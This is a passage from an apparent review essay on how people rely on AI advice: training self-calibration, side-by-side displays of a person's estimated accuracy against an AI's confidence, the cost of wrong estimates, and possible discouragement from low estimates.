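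In the experiment with 94 people, participants gave an answer and a confidence between 50% and 100%, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision. Those with a higher calibration error showed more under-reliance (a correlation of 0.40) and over-reliance (0.34). Part of this relationship probably comes from skill, so it is weaker support for training than it first appears. The study counts under-reliance and over-reliance in the older way, which includes errors that the AI's advice did not cause. A participant who is poor at the task will make more of these errors, and she will also have a larger calibration error if she is about as confident as everyone else.

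### Three ways to train self-confidence

The next experiment compared three training methods against no training. Its 241 participants judged ten profiles to get used to the task, then 20 more with their assigned method, all without AI.

Before stating their confidence, participants in one group had to write down which details in the profile favoured the other answer and the most likely reason their own answer might be wrong. For the married salesman, a participant might note that pay in sales varies widely. The method draws on research suggesting that people look for evidence that supports what they already think.

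Another group bet on their answers. Each participant had 200 coins, worth a dollar in all, and could stake up to ten on each profile. A correct answer won the stake and a wrong one lost it. The bets were meant to make participants think about how sure they really were. However, a participant with a chance p of being right has an expected gain of the stake × (2p − 1), which is positive whenever p is above 50%. The bet that pays best on average is therefore ten coins whether the participant is 55% or 95% sure, so the scheme gives little reason to tell the two apart. Participants could also lose at most five cents on a profile.

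In the last method, participants judged 20 extra profiles before the main task. After each one they saw the right answer and whether they had been too sure, not sure enough or about right. At the end they saw their accuracy beside their average confidence, with a chart that broke both down by confidence level.

The groups that argued against themselves, placed bets, or received feedback were all more accurate than the untrained group, perhaps because the methods made them think harder. Arguing against oneself and feedback also reduced calibration error, but betting did not. Participants found arguing against themselves more complex and mentally demanding than the other methods. The untrained group's confidence was the least accurate, yet they rated it as more appropriate than the argument and feedback groups rated theirs, so the people who most need training may not see a need for it.

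### What feedback changed when the AI was present

Ma's group chose feedback for an experiment with an AI because it improved calibration without making the task less pleasant. In the experiment, 57 participants first completed the feedback session, while the other 60 only practised briefly. Everyone then judged 20 profiles, giving an initial answer and their confidence in it before seeing the AI's recommendation and confidence. The AI was right on 75% of the profiles.

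| Measure | Trained group compared with untrained group |
|---|---|
| Calibration error | Lower |
| Accuracy of first answers | Higher |
| Accuracy of final decisions | Higher |
| Following whoever was more confident in a disagreement | More often |
| Under-reliance | Lower |
| Over-reliance | No significant difference |
| Agreement rate | No significant difference |
| Switching rate | No significant difference |
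| Accuracy when the first answer and the AI disagreed | No significant difference |

Training made people more likely to use the two confidence figures as intended. They switched answers about as often as people without the training, but they chose better which disagreements to switch on.

The trained group's lower under-reliance is not clear evidence that they used advice better, because the feedback session also gave them 20 extra practice cases with answers. The study measures under-reliance as the share of the AI's correct recommendations on which the final decision was wrong. If a participant ignores the AI, and practice raises her own accuracy on the profiles the AI gets right from 70% to 78%, her under-reliance falls from 30% to 22% even though she treats advice the same way as before. The trained group's first answers were in fact more accurate, at 78%, and their final decisions were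 not significantly more accurate than their first answers. Accuracy in disagreements with the AI, the measure that depends least on skill, did not differ significantly between the groups.

Better skill helps anyone who has to make these decisions, so Ma's group recommends the method as training. But the experiment can't show how much the improvement in self-knowledge contributed. A third group that got the same 20 cases and answers but no feedback on confidence would separate the effects of better self-knowledge and better skill.

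Following whichever is more confident, the person or the AI, also leads to more errors when the AI's confidence is misleading. Trained people made fewer errors than untrained people when the AI was confident and right or unsure and wrong, but more errors when it was confident and wrong or unsure and right. The method for choosing profiles produced about 13 of the first kind and seven of the second. The seven would remain even if both the person and the AI were well calibrated, because an AI that is right on six of ten low-confidence cases should be unsure about those six.

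### Whom the training helps

Feedback lowers the confidence of people who overrate themselves and raises it for those who underrate themselves. It may not help both groups equally. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, gave 249 people multiple-choice logic questions with an AI that was right on two thirds of them. Participants answered six questions, then four, then six more. After each set of six, they guessed how many they had got right. For about half of them, the middle four questions were a tutorial that showed the correct answer and explained why any wrong choice was wrong.

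On the first six questions, 101 people overrated their own accuracy. They switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 50% for those who underrated themselves and 53% for those who judged themselves correctly. Agarwal and colleagues found the same pattern using a different method.

After the tutorial, people's average error in guessing their own scores fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. The results for decisions went in opposite directions.

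| Group | Accuracy before tutorial | Accuracy after | Accuracy in disagreements before | Accuracy in disagreements after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrated themselves (50 people) | 46% | 51% | 27% | 41% |
| Underrated themselves (37 people) | 73% | 55% | 68% | 44% |

The gains among people who overrated themselves just missed significance after He and colleagues corrected for testing several hypotheses (p = .013 for disagreements, against a threshold of .0125). The losses among people who underrated themselves were clearly significant. He and colleagues suggest that these participants may have come to think themselves better than the AI, or may have lost faith in it after seeing it get two of the four tutorial questions wrong. A general loss of faith fits poorly with their switching rate, which was 47% before the tutorial and 48% after it.

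Luck could explain much of both results. People who score unusually well on six questions are likely to have guessed their score too low, and those who score badly are likely to have guessed too high. Sorting people by the gap between guess and score puts many lucky participants in one group and many unlucky ones in the other, and both groups' scores will tend to move back towards the average on the next six questions. The average was 57%, and the two groups moved to 55% and 51%. The error in their guesses would also shrink, because the analysis left out everyone who had guessed correctly at the start. A comparison with participants who had no tutorial could show how much of the movement was luck, but the before-and-after analysis did not include them. When He and colleagues compared all participants on the final six questions, the tutorial had no significant effect.

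A tutorial that raises the confidence of people who were doing well could make them overrule good advice, so this possible harm still deserves a proper test. Few people would be at risk on the income question. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Beyond Awareness*, gave 128 people 20 profiles with feedback after each one, and classed 90.6% as overconfident and only one person (0.8%) as underconfident.

Cau and Spano also measured two thinking styles, need for cognition (how much a person enjoys mental effort) and actively open-minded thinking (readiness to weigh evidence against one's own view). Neither made a difference to accuracy or calibration in the feedback phase. In a further study, 159 people went through the feedback and then judged 20 more profiles with or without AI. Those who enjoyed mental effort rated their own abilities higher but were no more accurate. Open-minded thinkers were more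 accurate, agreed with the AI more and under-relied on it less. This suggests that willingness to reconsider may matter as much as an accurate view of oneself, although the study did not try to change these traits.

The same study casts doubt on whether feedback alone helps. People who were told whether they were overconfident, but then worked without AI, became neither more accurate nor better calibrated on the next 20 profiles. This does not flatly contradict *Are You Really Sure?*, which compared trained people with untrained ones. All of Cau and Spano's participants received the feedback, so any early benefit would already have raised their starting scores.

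### Self-confidence drifts towards the AI's

Training works only if the AI doesn't influence people's self-confidence once they start working with it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, tested this with 270 people, who judged 120 income profiles in three blocks of forty. They worked alone in the first and last blocks and with an AI in the middle one. The AI was right on 80% of its profiles, and its average confidence was 80.4%. Participants working alone were right on about 64%.

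Participants' average self-confidence moved closer to the AI's average in the middle block, and part of this shift remained in the last block, when they worked without the AI. The changes were modest, at about 0.4 and 0.3 standard deviations. Participants stated their confidence on each profile before seeing the AI's, so the shift must have come from the profiles they had already done with it. Practice may explain some of the shift, because nobody worked through all three blocks without an AI. However, earlier experiments found that people's confidence converges in the same way when they work with one another.

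A person who is right on 64% of profiles and adopts the AI's 80% confidence is overconfident by 16 points. Adopting that figure could improve the calibration of someone who started at 95%, but she would be copying the AI without learning anything about her own accuracy. In both cases her confidence ends up close to the AI's, so comparing them no longer shows her that the AI is more accurate. Cau and Spano similarly found that calibration improved for people who answered first and then saw the AI's advice, which they attribute to people copying the AI's answers and confidence.

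Li and colleagues also found that the drift was weaker when participants learned the right answer after each profile. This supports training people with feedback, provided the feedback continues. Someone who rarely learns how her cases turned out would benefit from the training at first but have little to protect that benefit afterwards. The 2023 display avoids this problem because it based its estimate on people's unaided decisions. A display that corrected a person's reported confidence would be vulnerable to the drift.

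### Training compared with the display

Ma's group did not directly compare training with the display, and the two studies used different profiles, so we can't tell from their accuracy figures which is better. The two approaches also differ in their practical demands, which are easier to compare.

| | Training with feedback | Side-by-side display |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | About 20 cases with known answers | About 20 of the person's decisions and a large archive of similar solved cases |
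| Time at the start | 20 practice cases | 20 decisions, then editing rules |
| Time on each case | Judging one's own confidence | Reading two figures |
| Whose figure it is | Her own | The system's |
| What it can take into account | Anything she notices | Only recorded attributes |

Training would work for X-rays or letters, which the 2023 method does not suit. It also leaves the person better at the task, which matters if the AI is unavailable. The display goes out of date when the person's skill changes, and training does when their confidence drifts from their actual accuracy.

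People have less reason to doubt their own estimate of their accuracy than one from software, and a quarter of the display group ignored the estimate they were shown. But trusting their own estimate more helps only if it is accurate, and the fact-checkers trusted theirs too much after 30 rounds of feedback. Training that shows people a poor record may also discourage them, as a low estimate on a display may.

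On a single case, self-confidence could be more informative, because it can reflect something the person has just noticed. But this requires their confidence to rise and fall with their accuracy from case to case. Calibration error does not measure that relationship, and Ma and colleagues' small 2023 check found no sign of it on the income question. A participant who learns from training only that they are right about 72% of the time would follow the AI whenever its confidence was above 72%. This is nearly the same as using the 70% confidence threshold, which would have done about as well as the display on the 2023 profiles.

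## What a wrong estimate does to the decision

A wrong estimate of a person's likely correctness lowers her accuracy only if it puts her figure and the AI's confidence in the wrong order. Suppose she is right on 80% of cases like the one in front of her, and the AI's 70% confidence is accurate. If the display shows 72% or 95% for her, her figure is still the higher one and she still does best to keep her answer. If it shows 60% and she follows the higher figure, she takes the AI's answers and is right 70% of the time instead of 80%.

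The error in the display is 20 points, but she loses only 10, which is the true gap between her and the AI:

loss = |her true chance − the AI's true chance| if the display reverses their order, and 0 if it does not

The whole loss comes from cases where she and the AI disagree. If their errors are independent, that happens in 38 cases out of 100. She is right in 24 of these and the AI in 14, so by always deferring she loses 24 right answers and gains 14.

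An error reverses the order of the person and the AI only if it is at least as large as the true gap between their chances of being correct, so choosing the wrong one never lowers the chance of a correct answer by more than the error. Small errors reverse the order only when the two chances are nearly equal, and then either choice is about as good. Errors in the two figures can also cancel, so if both are 10 points too high, the order is still right.

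Even accurate figures sometimes lead to wrong answers. In the example, someone who rightly keeps her own answer is still wrong in 14 of the 38 disagreements. Ma and colleagues note that this is unavoidable because both figures are only probabilities. One bad outcome therefore doesn't show that the estimate was bad. They also warn that overestimating a physician's likely correctness could give her false confidence in a diagnosis. A ten-point loss in diagnostic accuracy can mean a hundred more wrong diagnoses per thousand.

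### The noise in ten neighbours

The 2023 method estimates a person's accuracy by applying her rules to the ten most similar past cases. If we treat the ten as independent draws, each with a 70% chance that her rules are right, the standard error of the share she gets right is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 10) ≈ 0.14, or about 14 points.

The AI's confidence in that study averaged 60% on half of the profiles and 80% on the other half. Someone whose true accuracy is 70% is 10 points away from each average, which is less than one standard error.

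If her true chance of being right is 70%, she should defer to an AI at 80%. But there is a 15% chance that her rules get nine or ten neighbours right, which puts her estimate above the AI's, and a 23% chance that they get exactly eight right, which is a tie. She should keep her own answer beside an AI at 60%, but there is a 15% chance that her rules get five or fewer right, which puts her estimate below the AI's, and a 20% chance that they get six right, which is another tie. If chance settles the ties, the estimate ranks her and the AI in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. Following the wrong order lowers her chance of being right by 10 percentage points.

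Noise in the estimate removes about half of what the display could gain. With equal numbers of cases at the two levels, she and the AI would each score 70% alone, and perfect figures would raise that to 75%. With noisy estimates from ten neighbours, the expected score is about 72.4%, an average loss of about 2.6 points.

The formula pulls estimates towards 50%, which shifts the errors in the AI's favour. If all ten neighbours are at distance 0.5, six right answers give an estimate of 58%, below an AI confidence of 60%. The display would then wrongly favour the AI on 35% of the low-confidence cases and wrongly favour her on 15% of the high-confidence ones. The average loss is about the same, but most of it now comes from cases where she should have trusted herself.

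This calculation is rough. Ten neighbours with different chances would scatter slightly less than ten identical ones. But the calculation also assumes that her rules describe her perfectly, and the edited rules in the 2023 test mispredicted about one answer in five. Similar profiles also share neighbours, so an unlucky set of ten could lower her figure on many profiles like the salesman's. Cutting the standard error to 5 points would take 84 neighbours, and the extra ones would resemble him less.

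### Errors that repeat

Other errors push the comparison in the same direction again and again.

| Source of error | Effect on the display | When it recurs |
|---|---|---|
| Too few similar cases | Her figure is too high or too low by chance | On similar profiles |
| She has learned | Her figure is too low | Until someone updates the model |
| She is tired | Her figure is too high | Whenever she is tired |
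| The case is unusual | Her figure is too close to 50% | On most unusual cases |
| The method underrates her group | Her figure is too low | On every case of that kind |
| The AI is overconfident | The AI's figure is too high | For every user |

If a trainee improves from 60% to 80% accuracy but the display still shows 60%, she loses 10 points by deferring to the AI in cases where its confidence is 70%. That is about four times the average loss from noise. Tiredness can make the displayed estimate too high. If her accuracy drops from 80% to 65% late in a shift and the display still shows 80%, she loses 5 points by keeping her own answers in those same cases.

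Errors about groups are harder to notice because the estimates can be right on average. Suppose a method based on pooled data gives everyone 70% on some kind of case, but half of the users are correct 80% of the time and the other half 60%. The estimate is calibrated across all users. But when it appears beside an AI's 75%, the stronger half defer when they should not and lose 5 percentage points of accuracy, while the weaker half lose nothing by deferring.

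The 2023 method fits rules to each person, which reduces this danger but does not remove it. Someone who decides by intuition, or who finds the rule editor hard to use, may get rules that underrate her. All participants in the main experiment had a degree and spoke English as their first language. Ma and colleagues report participants' ages and sexes, but not whether the estimates were equally accurate for each group.

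An overconfident AI can also lead a person to defer when she should rely on her own judgment. If the display correctly puts her accuracy at 75%, and the AI shows 85% confidence but is right only 70% of the time, deferring lowers her accuracy by 5 points. This error is the easiest to fix, because developers usually have plenty of data on the AI. Nizri and colleagues had about 145,000 daily weather records, and recalibration cut their rain model's average calibration error from 8.9 points to 0.8 without reducing its accuracy. By contrast, a designer may have only 20 decisions from which to estimate a person's accuracy.

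### How people respond to misleading figures

Experiments on misleading figures have mostly concerned the AI's confidence, so their results carry over to a figure about oneself only in part.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, then saw an AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on ten puzzles. The label was helpful on eight puzzles (high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one), misleading on seven, and medium on five.

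The advice raised accuracy by 20 points on the puzzles with helpful labels and by 2 points on those with misleading ones. Misleading labels increased both over-reliance and under-reliance. When people had the right answer and the advice was wrong, the ratio of switching to keeping their answer was 0.46 with misleading labels and 0.14 with helpful ones. When people had a wrong answer and the advice was right, the ratio of keeping to switching was 6.29 with misleading labels and 0.54 with helpful ones. Some of these differences may come from the puzzles, which differed between the two sets, or from the order people saw them in, which was the same for everyone.

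Participants barely noticed when the labels were misleading. On a four-point scale, they rated the advice 2.21 for usefulness when the labels were helpful and 2.09 when they were misleading. Ratings differed more by confidence level, at 2.48 for high and 1.87 for low. A designer who relied on user ratings would probably miss a bad correctness estimate too.

A wrong estimate of a person's own correctness should have similar effects, since a high estimate encourages her to keep her answer, just as a low AI label does. But the experiment is close to a worst case, because its misleading labels were always the reverse of the truth, whereas a noisy estimate is often nearly right. People also have other evidence about their own ability, and a quarter of the 2023 display group ignored their figures.

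With quick feedback, people can learn to correct some errors. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people each make 50 judgements about whether an AI was right about which colour of moving dots was most common. The colours were equally common, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. After each judgement, participants found out whether the AI was right, which it was half the time.

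| When the AI was probably right | Correct judgements, first ten trials | Correct judgements, last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Confidence above about 75% (overconfident AI) | 55% | 87% |
| Confidence above about 25% (underconfident AI) | 62% | 88% |
| Confidence below 50% (reversed) | 42% | 69% |

People adjusted well to confidence that was always too high or always too low. In the reversed group, 44% failed to get more than 60% right in the last 20 trials, against fewer than 15% in the other groups. Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a simple model:

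log-odds that the AI is right, as the person sees it = b + w × log-odds of the displayed confidence

After each answer, a user adjusts b, her general trust in the AI, and w, the weight she gives to its confidence. She could similarly learn that her own figure always runs low, or that the formula squeezes it towards 50%. She could not learn to correct noise from ten neighbours, because it follows no steady pattern. She would also need to learn the right answers quickly, in which case the software could use them to correct the figure directly. Learning would probably take longer in practice, since the confidence signal in the experiment was so clear that an ideal observer could have got 97% right.

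With a side-by-side display, a nine-point error that favours the party less likely to be right reverses the order of the two figures whenever the true gap is less than nine points. Nearly half of the 2023 display group said they followed the higher figure, at least in disagreements. In the rain and loan experiments by Nizri and colleagues, removing most of the model's calibration error hardly changed what people did, but those participants acted on a single probability, so the result may not apply to side-by-side displays.

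Another result from that work is more encouraging for the display. People tend to treat a high probability as lower than it is, and Nizri and colleagues describe this with a curve from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh risks:

perceived probability = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.71

On this curve, people treat 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% as about 53%, 60%, 68% and 79%. Because the curve always rises, someone who misreads both her own percentage and the AI's this way still ranks them in the same order. The order could change if she read a percentage about herself differently from one about a machine, and these experiments did not test whether people do.

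An older experiment suggests that a few bad errors can make people distrust later, accurate confidence figures. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023, *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*) showed participants 60 made-up questions with an AI's answers and confidence. Participants judged whether each answer was right, bet up to ten cents on their judgement, and then learned the truth. For some participants, the AI gave five confidently wrong answers after the first ten questions. They bet 5 cents on average and judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 7 cents and 89% in a group that never saw such errors. Their bets stayed low long after the AI's confidence had become reliable again.

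Right answers with low confidence reduced bets less than wrong answers with high confidence, but cut later earnings almost as much. People earned about 5.2 cents per question without any misleading answers, 4.2 cents after low-confidence right answers and 4.0 cents after high-confidence wrong ones. Distrust also spread between topics, so people who saw confident mistakes in mathematics bet less on trivia, and vice versa.

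A person who often sees the estimate of her own correctness turn out wrong might stop using it, and perhaps the AI's confidence figure too, since the same system produces both. This could happen only if she learns the outcomes, which participants in the 2023 income study did not. It could happen even when the estimates are accurate, because a person with an accurate estimate of 80% is still wrong one time in five.

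### Separating right answers from wrong ones

An estimate of a person's correctness can match her average accuracy and still be useless for deciding when to defer to the AI. Suppose she is right on 90% of one half of her cases and 50% of the other half, and the AI is right on 70% of each half. The table shows what happens if she follows whichever is higher, her estimated correctness or the AI's confidence.

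| Figure shown on her strong half | Figure shown on her weak half | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 50% | 80% |
| 80% | 60% | 80% |
| 95% | 75% | 70% |

An estimate of 70% for every case is calibrated but doesn't help her, because it doesn't show which cases are her strong ones. Estimates of 80% for her strong cases and 60% for her weak ones are not calibrated, but they work as well as the true figures because they fall on the correct sides of the AI's 70%. Estimates of 95% and 75% separate her strong and weak cases equally well, but they are so high that both exceed the AI's 70%, and she never defers to it. An estimate has to separate her strong cases from her weak ones and be accurate enough near the AI's figure to fall on the correct side of it.

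Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested the value of metacognitive sensitivity, their term for how well an AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Like Shi and colleagues, they scored it by how often a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, so 50% is chance. Each of 110 participants judged 100 times which of four dot colours was most common. Each time, they saw an AI's answer and confidence, could revise their own answer, and then learned the right one.

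| AI's accuracy | Separation | People's accuracy before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 50% | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 76% | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 89% | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 99% | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 99% | 57% | 78% |

Better separation raised final accuracy from 67% to 78%, even though the AI was no more accurate. The weaker AI with excellent separation helped people as much as the best of the stronger ones. Each group had only 21 to 23 people, but the trend was clear (p < .001).

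The benefit would be smaller for the estimate of a person's own correctness. The researchers simulated the AI, so they could give its right answers high confidence and its wrong ones low confidence almost perfectly. No estimate can separate a person's right and wrong answers that well when her mistakes are partly luck. In the example with 90% and 50%, even an estimate that matched her true chances would have a separation score of only 74%.

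Li and Steyvers also worked out that a person should switch to the AI once its confidence reaches the point where it is as likely to be right as she is. An error in the estimate of her accuracy moves that point, and their formula for combined accuracy can be used to calculate how much accuracy is lost. For example, a person who is right 80% of the time but is shown an estimate of 60%, working with an AI that is right 70% of the time, would switch when the AI's confidence is still too low.

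| Separation in the AI's confidence | Accuracy lost through the wrong figure |
|---|---|
| 50% (the AI always shows 70%) | 10 points |
| 76% | About 3 points |
| 99% | About 0.3 points |

When the AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones well, few answers have a confidence near the switching point, so a wrong estimate that moves this point changes few decisions. The calculation assumes that the person's chance of being right does not depend on the AI's confidence. In the 2023 study, the separation was weak, at about 62% counting only the high and low groups of profiles, so errors in a person's estimate could do a lot of harm.

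### Possible remedies

Ma and colleagues suggest telling people how uncertain the estimate is. A range would do this, but it would be very wide. For seven right answers out of ten, a standard 95% range runs from about 40% to 89%, which includes both of the AI's typical confidence levels. Most displays would then correctly show that the comparison is unsettled, but this wouldn't help anyone choose. Ma and colleagues did not test a range. The nearest evidence comes from the puzzle experiment by Fregosi and colleagues, where the medium confidence label produced the least over-reliance of the three labels (a ratio of 0.07). But people shown this label were more likely to keep a wrong answer despite correct advice than people shown high confidence. The label appeared on only five puzzles.

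Hiding near-ties would avoid a recommendation based on 66% against 65%. It would save little accuracy, because picking the wrong side loses little when the true chances are nearly equal. With a standard error of 14 points, the average loss in accuracy is about 0.9 points when the true gap is 2 points, and 2.5 points when it is about 11. The software can also use only the displayed gap, and two figures that look equal may truly differ by 10 points. Hiding near-ties is therefore mainly a way to avoid false precision, and none of these studies tested it on a person's own figure.

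Updating the model accounts for learning and, if done often enough, tiredness. The 2023 method could do this without the correct answers to new cases, because it scores a person's rules on old ones. It would need new decisions made without the AI, since answers given after advice partly reflect the AI's judgement. On some cases, a system could ask for an answer before showing the AI's advice, then refit the person's rules to the latest 20 such answers. Ma and colleagues left updating to future work, so there is no evidence on how often it would be needed or whether it would make the estimates fluctuate.

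Testing by group means comparing the average estimate with actual unaided accuracy for each group of users. It takes little work where the correct answers are known. The second of the two small studies in 2023 had 18 women and 11 men, who each judged 20 profiles alone after the software had fitted their rules. That is enough data to reveal a gap of about ten points between the sexes, but not a much smaller one. A designer who found a gap would still have to find its cause, and a small group of users might not supply enough answers to test.

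Ma and colleagues tried only one of these remedies, letting people contest the estimate, and they tested it only in part. Editing the fitted rules did not significantly improve the software's predictions of people's later answers. The test did not measure whether editing made the higher figure go more often to whichever of the two, the person or the AI, was more likely to be correct. Participants edited the rules before the main task, so they could not object to a figure on a particular case.

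A button for raising one's own figure would be risky, because many people overrate themselves. The fact-checkers studied by Agarwal and colleagues treated their own 65% chance of being right as if it were 73%, and such a button could have let them put that error back into the display. Letting a person edit the rules that describe how she decides is safer, because the software still scores the new rules against real outcomes and she can't choose her own score. Editing rules doesn't help when she has seen something in a particular case that the records lack. She could instead note it and keep her answer, and the system could later check how often she was right when she did so.

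## What a low estimate does to the person

An accurate low estimate can lead a person to the right decision and still discourage them. Only the 2023 income study provides direct evidence of how people feel about seeing such an estimate.

### How participants reacted

In the exit survey, Ma and colleagues asked the 59 people in the display group what they thought of the two figures, and sorted the answers by theme.

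| Reaction | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Doubted that a system could estimate their ability | 14 | 23% |
| Felt confirmed when their figure was high and the AI agreed | 8 | 13.5% |
| Realised that the AI could be wrong | 6 | 10% |
| Lost confidence when their own figure was low | 5 | 8% |

The count leaves out unspecific praise such as "helpful", so it does not add up to 59. One of the five who lost confidence wrote, "I began to question my capability somewhat." With five people out of 59, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 18%. The question was open-ended, so others may have felt the same and written about something else. The five may also have overrated themselves, in which case losing some confidence may have done them good.

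The display group accepted the system's estimate of their ability less readily than the Adaptive Workflow group did, though participants generally found it acceptable. Ratings of autonomy, satisfaction and confidence in the decision process did not differ significantly between the designs. Averages can easily hide harm to a few people. If five of the 59 had each rated their confidence two points lower on the seven-point scale, the group's average would have fallen by only 0.17 points, too little to detect with groups of this size.

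The study lasted about 20 minutes. Participants had no professional pride in guessing incomes, nobody they worked with saw their figures, and they never had to see them again themselves. A radiologist who sees a low estimate of her own accuracy every day might learn to shrug it off, or it might wear her down. Ma and colleagues never tested people alone after they had used the display, so they could not have seen any loss of skill.

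A low estimate could do harm in at least four ways, each of which would need its own test. People might try less hard, defer to the AI when they are right, lose practice, or reject the system because they feel judged.

### Trying less hard

Someone who sees 55% for herself and 85% for the AI may reasonably decide not to give the profile much thought. But her 55% is based on decisions she made alone, presumably with care. If she now skims, her accuracy falls below 55% and the display doesn't show the drop. Fact-checkers spent less time on a statement when the AI was sure of it, even though they saw no estimate of their own accuracy.

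Research on feedback gives some reason to worry. Kluger and DeNisi, in *Feedback Interventions*, call feedback a double-edged sword. Their earlier review, *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), pooled 607 comparisons with about 23,700 observations. Feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but more than a third of the interventions lowered it. They propose that feedback works less well as it shifts attention from the task to the self. An estimate of a person's likely correctness is about her, and it doesn't show what she might be getting wrong about the salesman. However, the review covers feedback on work people had already done, while a correctness estimate is a forecast about a case they have yet to judge.

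Universities have tested forecasts more directly by showing students predictions of their own results, though this evidence also comes from another setting and concerns whole courses instead of single decisions. Hellings and Haelermans (2022) ran the largest of three randomised trials, *The effect of providing learning analytics on student behaviour and performance*. Hasan and Khan ran a much smaller one, *An AI-based intervention for improving undergraduate STEM learning*. Rotondi, Rudoler and colleagues (2023) tested a single email in *Using a Midterm Warning System to Improve Student Performance and Engagement*.

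| Trial | Students | What one group saw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellings and Haelermans | 556, programming, Netherlands | Predicted grade and chance of passing, with a weekly reminder | Slightly better online quizzes and exercises, no difference in exam grades or pass rates |
| Hasan and Khan | 65, discrete structures, United States | Three forecasts, from "You are Good" to "You are At-Risk" | 3 of 32 failed, against 9 of 33 without forecasts |
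| Rotondi and colleagues | 358, statistics, Canada | Predicted final grade, once | Average grade of 73.5%, against 72.1% without the email |

None of the three trials found that forecasts harmed students overall. The evidence of a gain in the smallest trial is weak, because it comes from a one-sided test (p = .035), and a two-sided test would probably not have been significant at the 5% level. In the end-of-course survey, 12 of the 14 students who said they used the forecasts reported working harder because of them at least some of the time.

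The average could still hide discouragement among weak students, who are the ones with low forecasts. Rotondi and colleagues' results speak against this, because the grade that cuts off the bottom quarter of students was higher in the email group. But final grades would miss any student who felt discouraged enough to withdraw. The email also cushioned bad news. Students with a predicted grade of C+ or lower got a list of places to find help, and the formula itself was gentle:

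predicted grade = 23.4 + 0.46 × first test + 0.23 × first assignment

A student who scored 50% on both saw a prediction of 58%.

One group in the Dutch trial may have done worse because of the dashboard. Among 110 students specialising in game development, those who used it scored 0.42 standard deviations lower in the exam, while among 162 software engineers they scored 0.24 higher. Both results were significant only at the 10% level, and Hellings and Haelermans looked at five specialisations. If the dashboard had no effect in any of them, there would be a 41% chance of at least one such result and an 8% chance of at least two. They suggest the difference arose because software engineers were more motivated to learn programming. Their prediction model also used each student's specialisation as an input, so two students with identical work could see different predicted grades.

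*A Preliminary Study of Grade Forecasting by Students* describes a 1971 experiment in which Beyer gave new university students forecasts of their first-semester averages, half of them biased upward. If lower forecasts discouraged students, those given inflated ones should have earned higher grades, but Beyer found no significant effect.

These results are mildly reassuring, but a student who gets a poor forecast has weeks to study before the exam. A person looking at the salesman's profile has a few seconds, and can only think harder or defer to the AI. To find out which people do, researchers would have to take people with the same low estimate, show it to a random half, and compare the two halves on how long they spend on each case and how accurate their first answers are. Comparing people with low estimates to people with high ones would mostly measure differences in skill.

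### Giving way when right

A low estimate harms a person when seeing it on some profiles makes her doubt herself on others, where she is a better judge than the AI. Giving up a right answer is not in itself a harm, because deferring to an AI that is likelier to be right always means losing a few.

Losing confidence could make people much more likely to adopt an AI answer that conflicts with their own. In the puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, being one point less confident was associated with about 1.7 times the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer. At those odds, someone who would have adopted 40% of conflicting answers would adopt 53%. But the experiment did not change anyone's confidence, and people who lose confidence because of a low estimate may behave differently from people who were unsure to begin with.

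People can also defer too much to an AI without seeing an estimate of their own correctness. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes experiments by Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck in which merely knowing that advice came from an AI could lead people to over-rely on it in risky decisions, even when it conflicted with other information they had or with their own interests. A low estimate would push people further toward deferring.

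In the 2023 study, on profiles where the AI's figure was higher but its answer was wrong, people who saw the figures were about as accurate as people whose software hid them. So seeing a low figure did no detectable extra damage to accuracy. This is weak evidence, because both designs that hid the figures showed the AI's recommendation straight away on those profiles, which also pushed people towards the wrong answer.

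A proper test would record people's first answers and count how often they abandon a right one, both on the profile with the low figure and on later profiles. *From metacognitive beliefs to strategy selection* has a useful design for isolating the effect of the message. After a memory task, the software showed some participants a percentile rank of 21, meaning they had done worse than 79% of other students. It showed others that they were above average and gave the rest no feedback. The feedback was fake, so it did not depend on how well anyone had done. The same design, applied to AI advice, would show how much a low figure by itself makes people defer to the AI. Researchers would have to tell participants afterwards that the figure was invented.

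### Losing practice

A display that works as intended leads a person to defer to the AI on the kinds of cases she judges least accurately, which are also the ones where she most needs practice. Suppose she is right on 60% of some kind of case and the AI on 75%. Deferring raises her accuracy by 15 points now. But if working through those cases with feedback would have brought her to 80% in six months, always deferring leaves her five points below what she could have reached, and much further below if the AI is unavailable.

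The estimate can then stay low even if she improves, because she always defers on those cases and the software gets few unaided answers with which to update it. Adaptive Workflow would share this problem, since it gives her independent practice only on the cases she already handles well. A system could avoid this by also asking for her answer first on some cases where her estimate is low, and by telling her the correct answer once it is known.

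The income study could not show any of this, since participants never learned the right answers and so had little chance to build skill they could lose. Measuring the loss would take months. Researchers would have to randomly assign workers to a tool with or without the display, then test both groups without AI on the kinds of case where their initial estimates were low. Average accuracy across all cases could hide the loss, because people would still be practising on the kinds where their estimates were higher.

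### Feeling judged

Fourteen people doubted the estimate in 2023, and one objected that the AI didn't know anything about him or her. That complaint is reasonable when the figure is based on 20 answers, and it doesn't mean that the person felt insulted. A clearer explanation of the estimate might persuade someone who doubts the method, but it would not help someone who dislikes being rated by a machine.

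Researchers could check who rejects their estimate to tell whether people doubt the method or are protecting their pride. If people doubt the method, those with high estimates should reject them about as often as those with low ones. If they are protecting their pride, rejection should rise as the estimate falls. It would also matter whether people who reject their own estimate stop using the AI's confidence, because they could then miss good advice.

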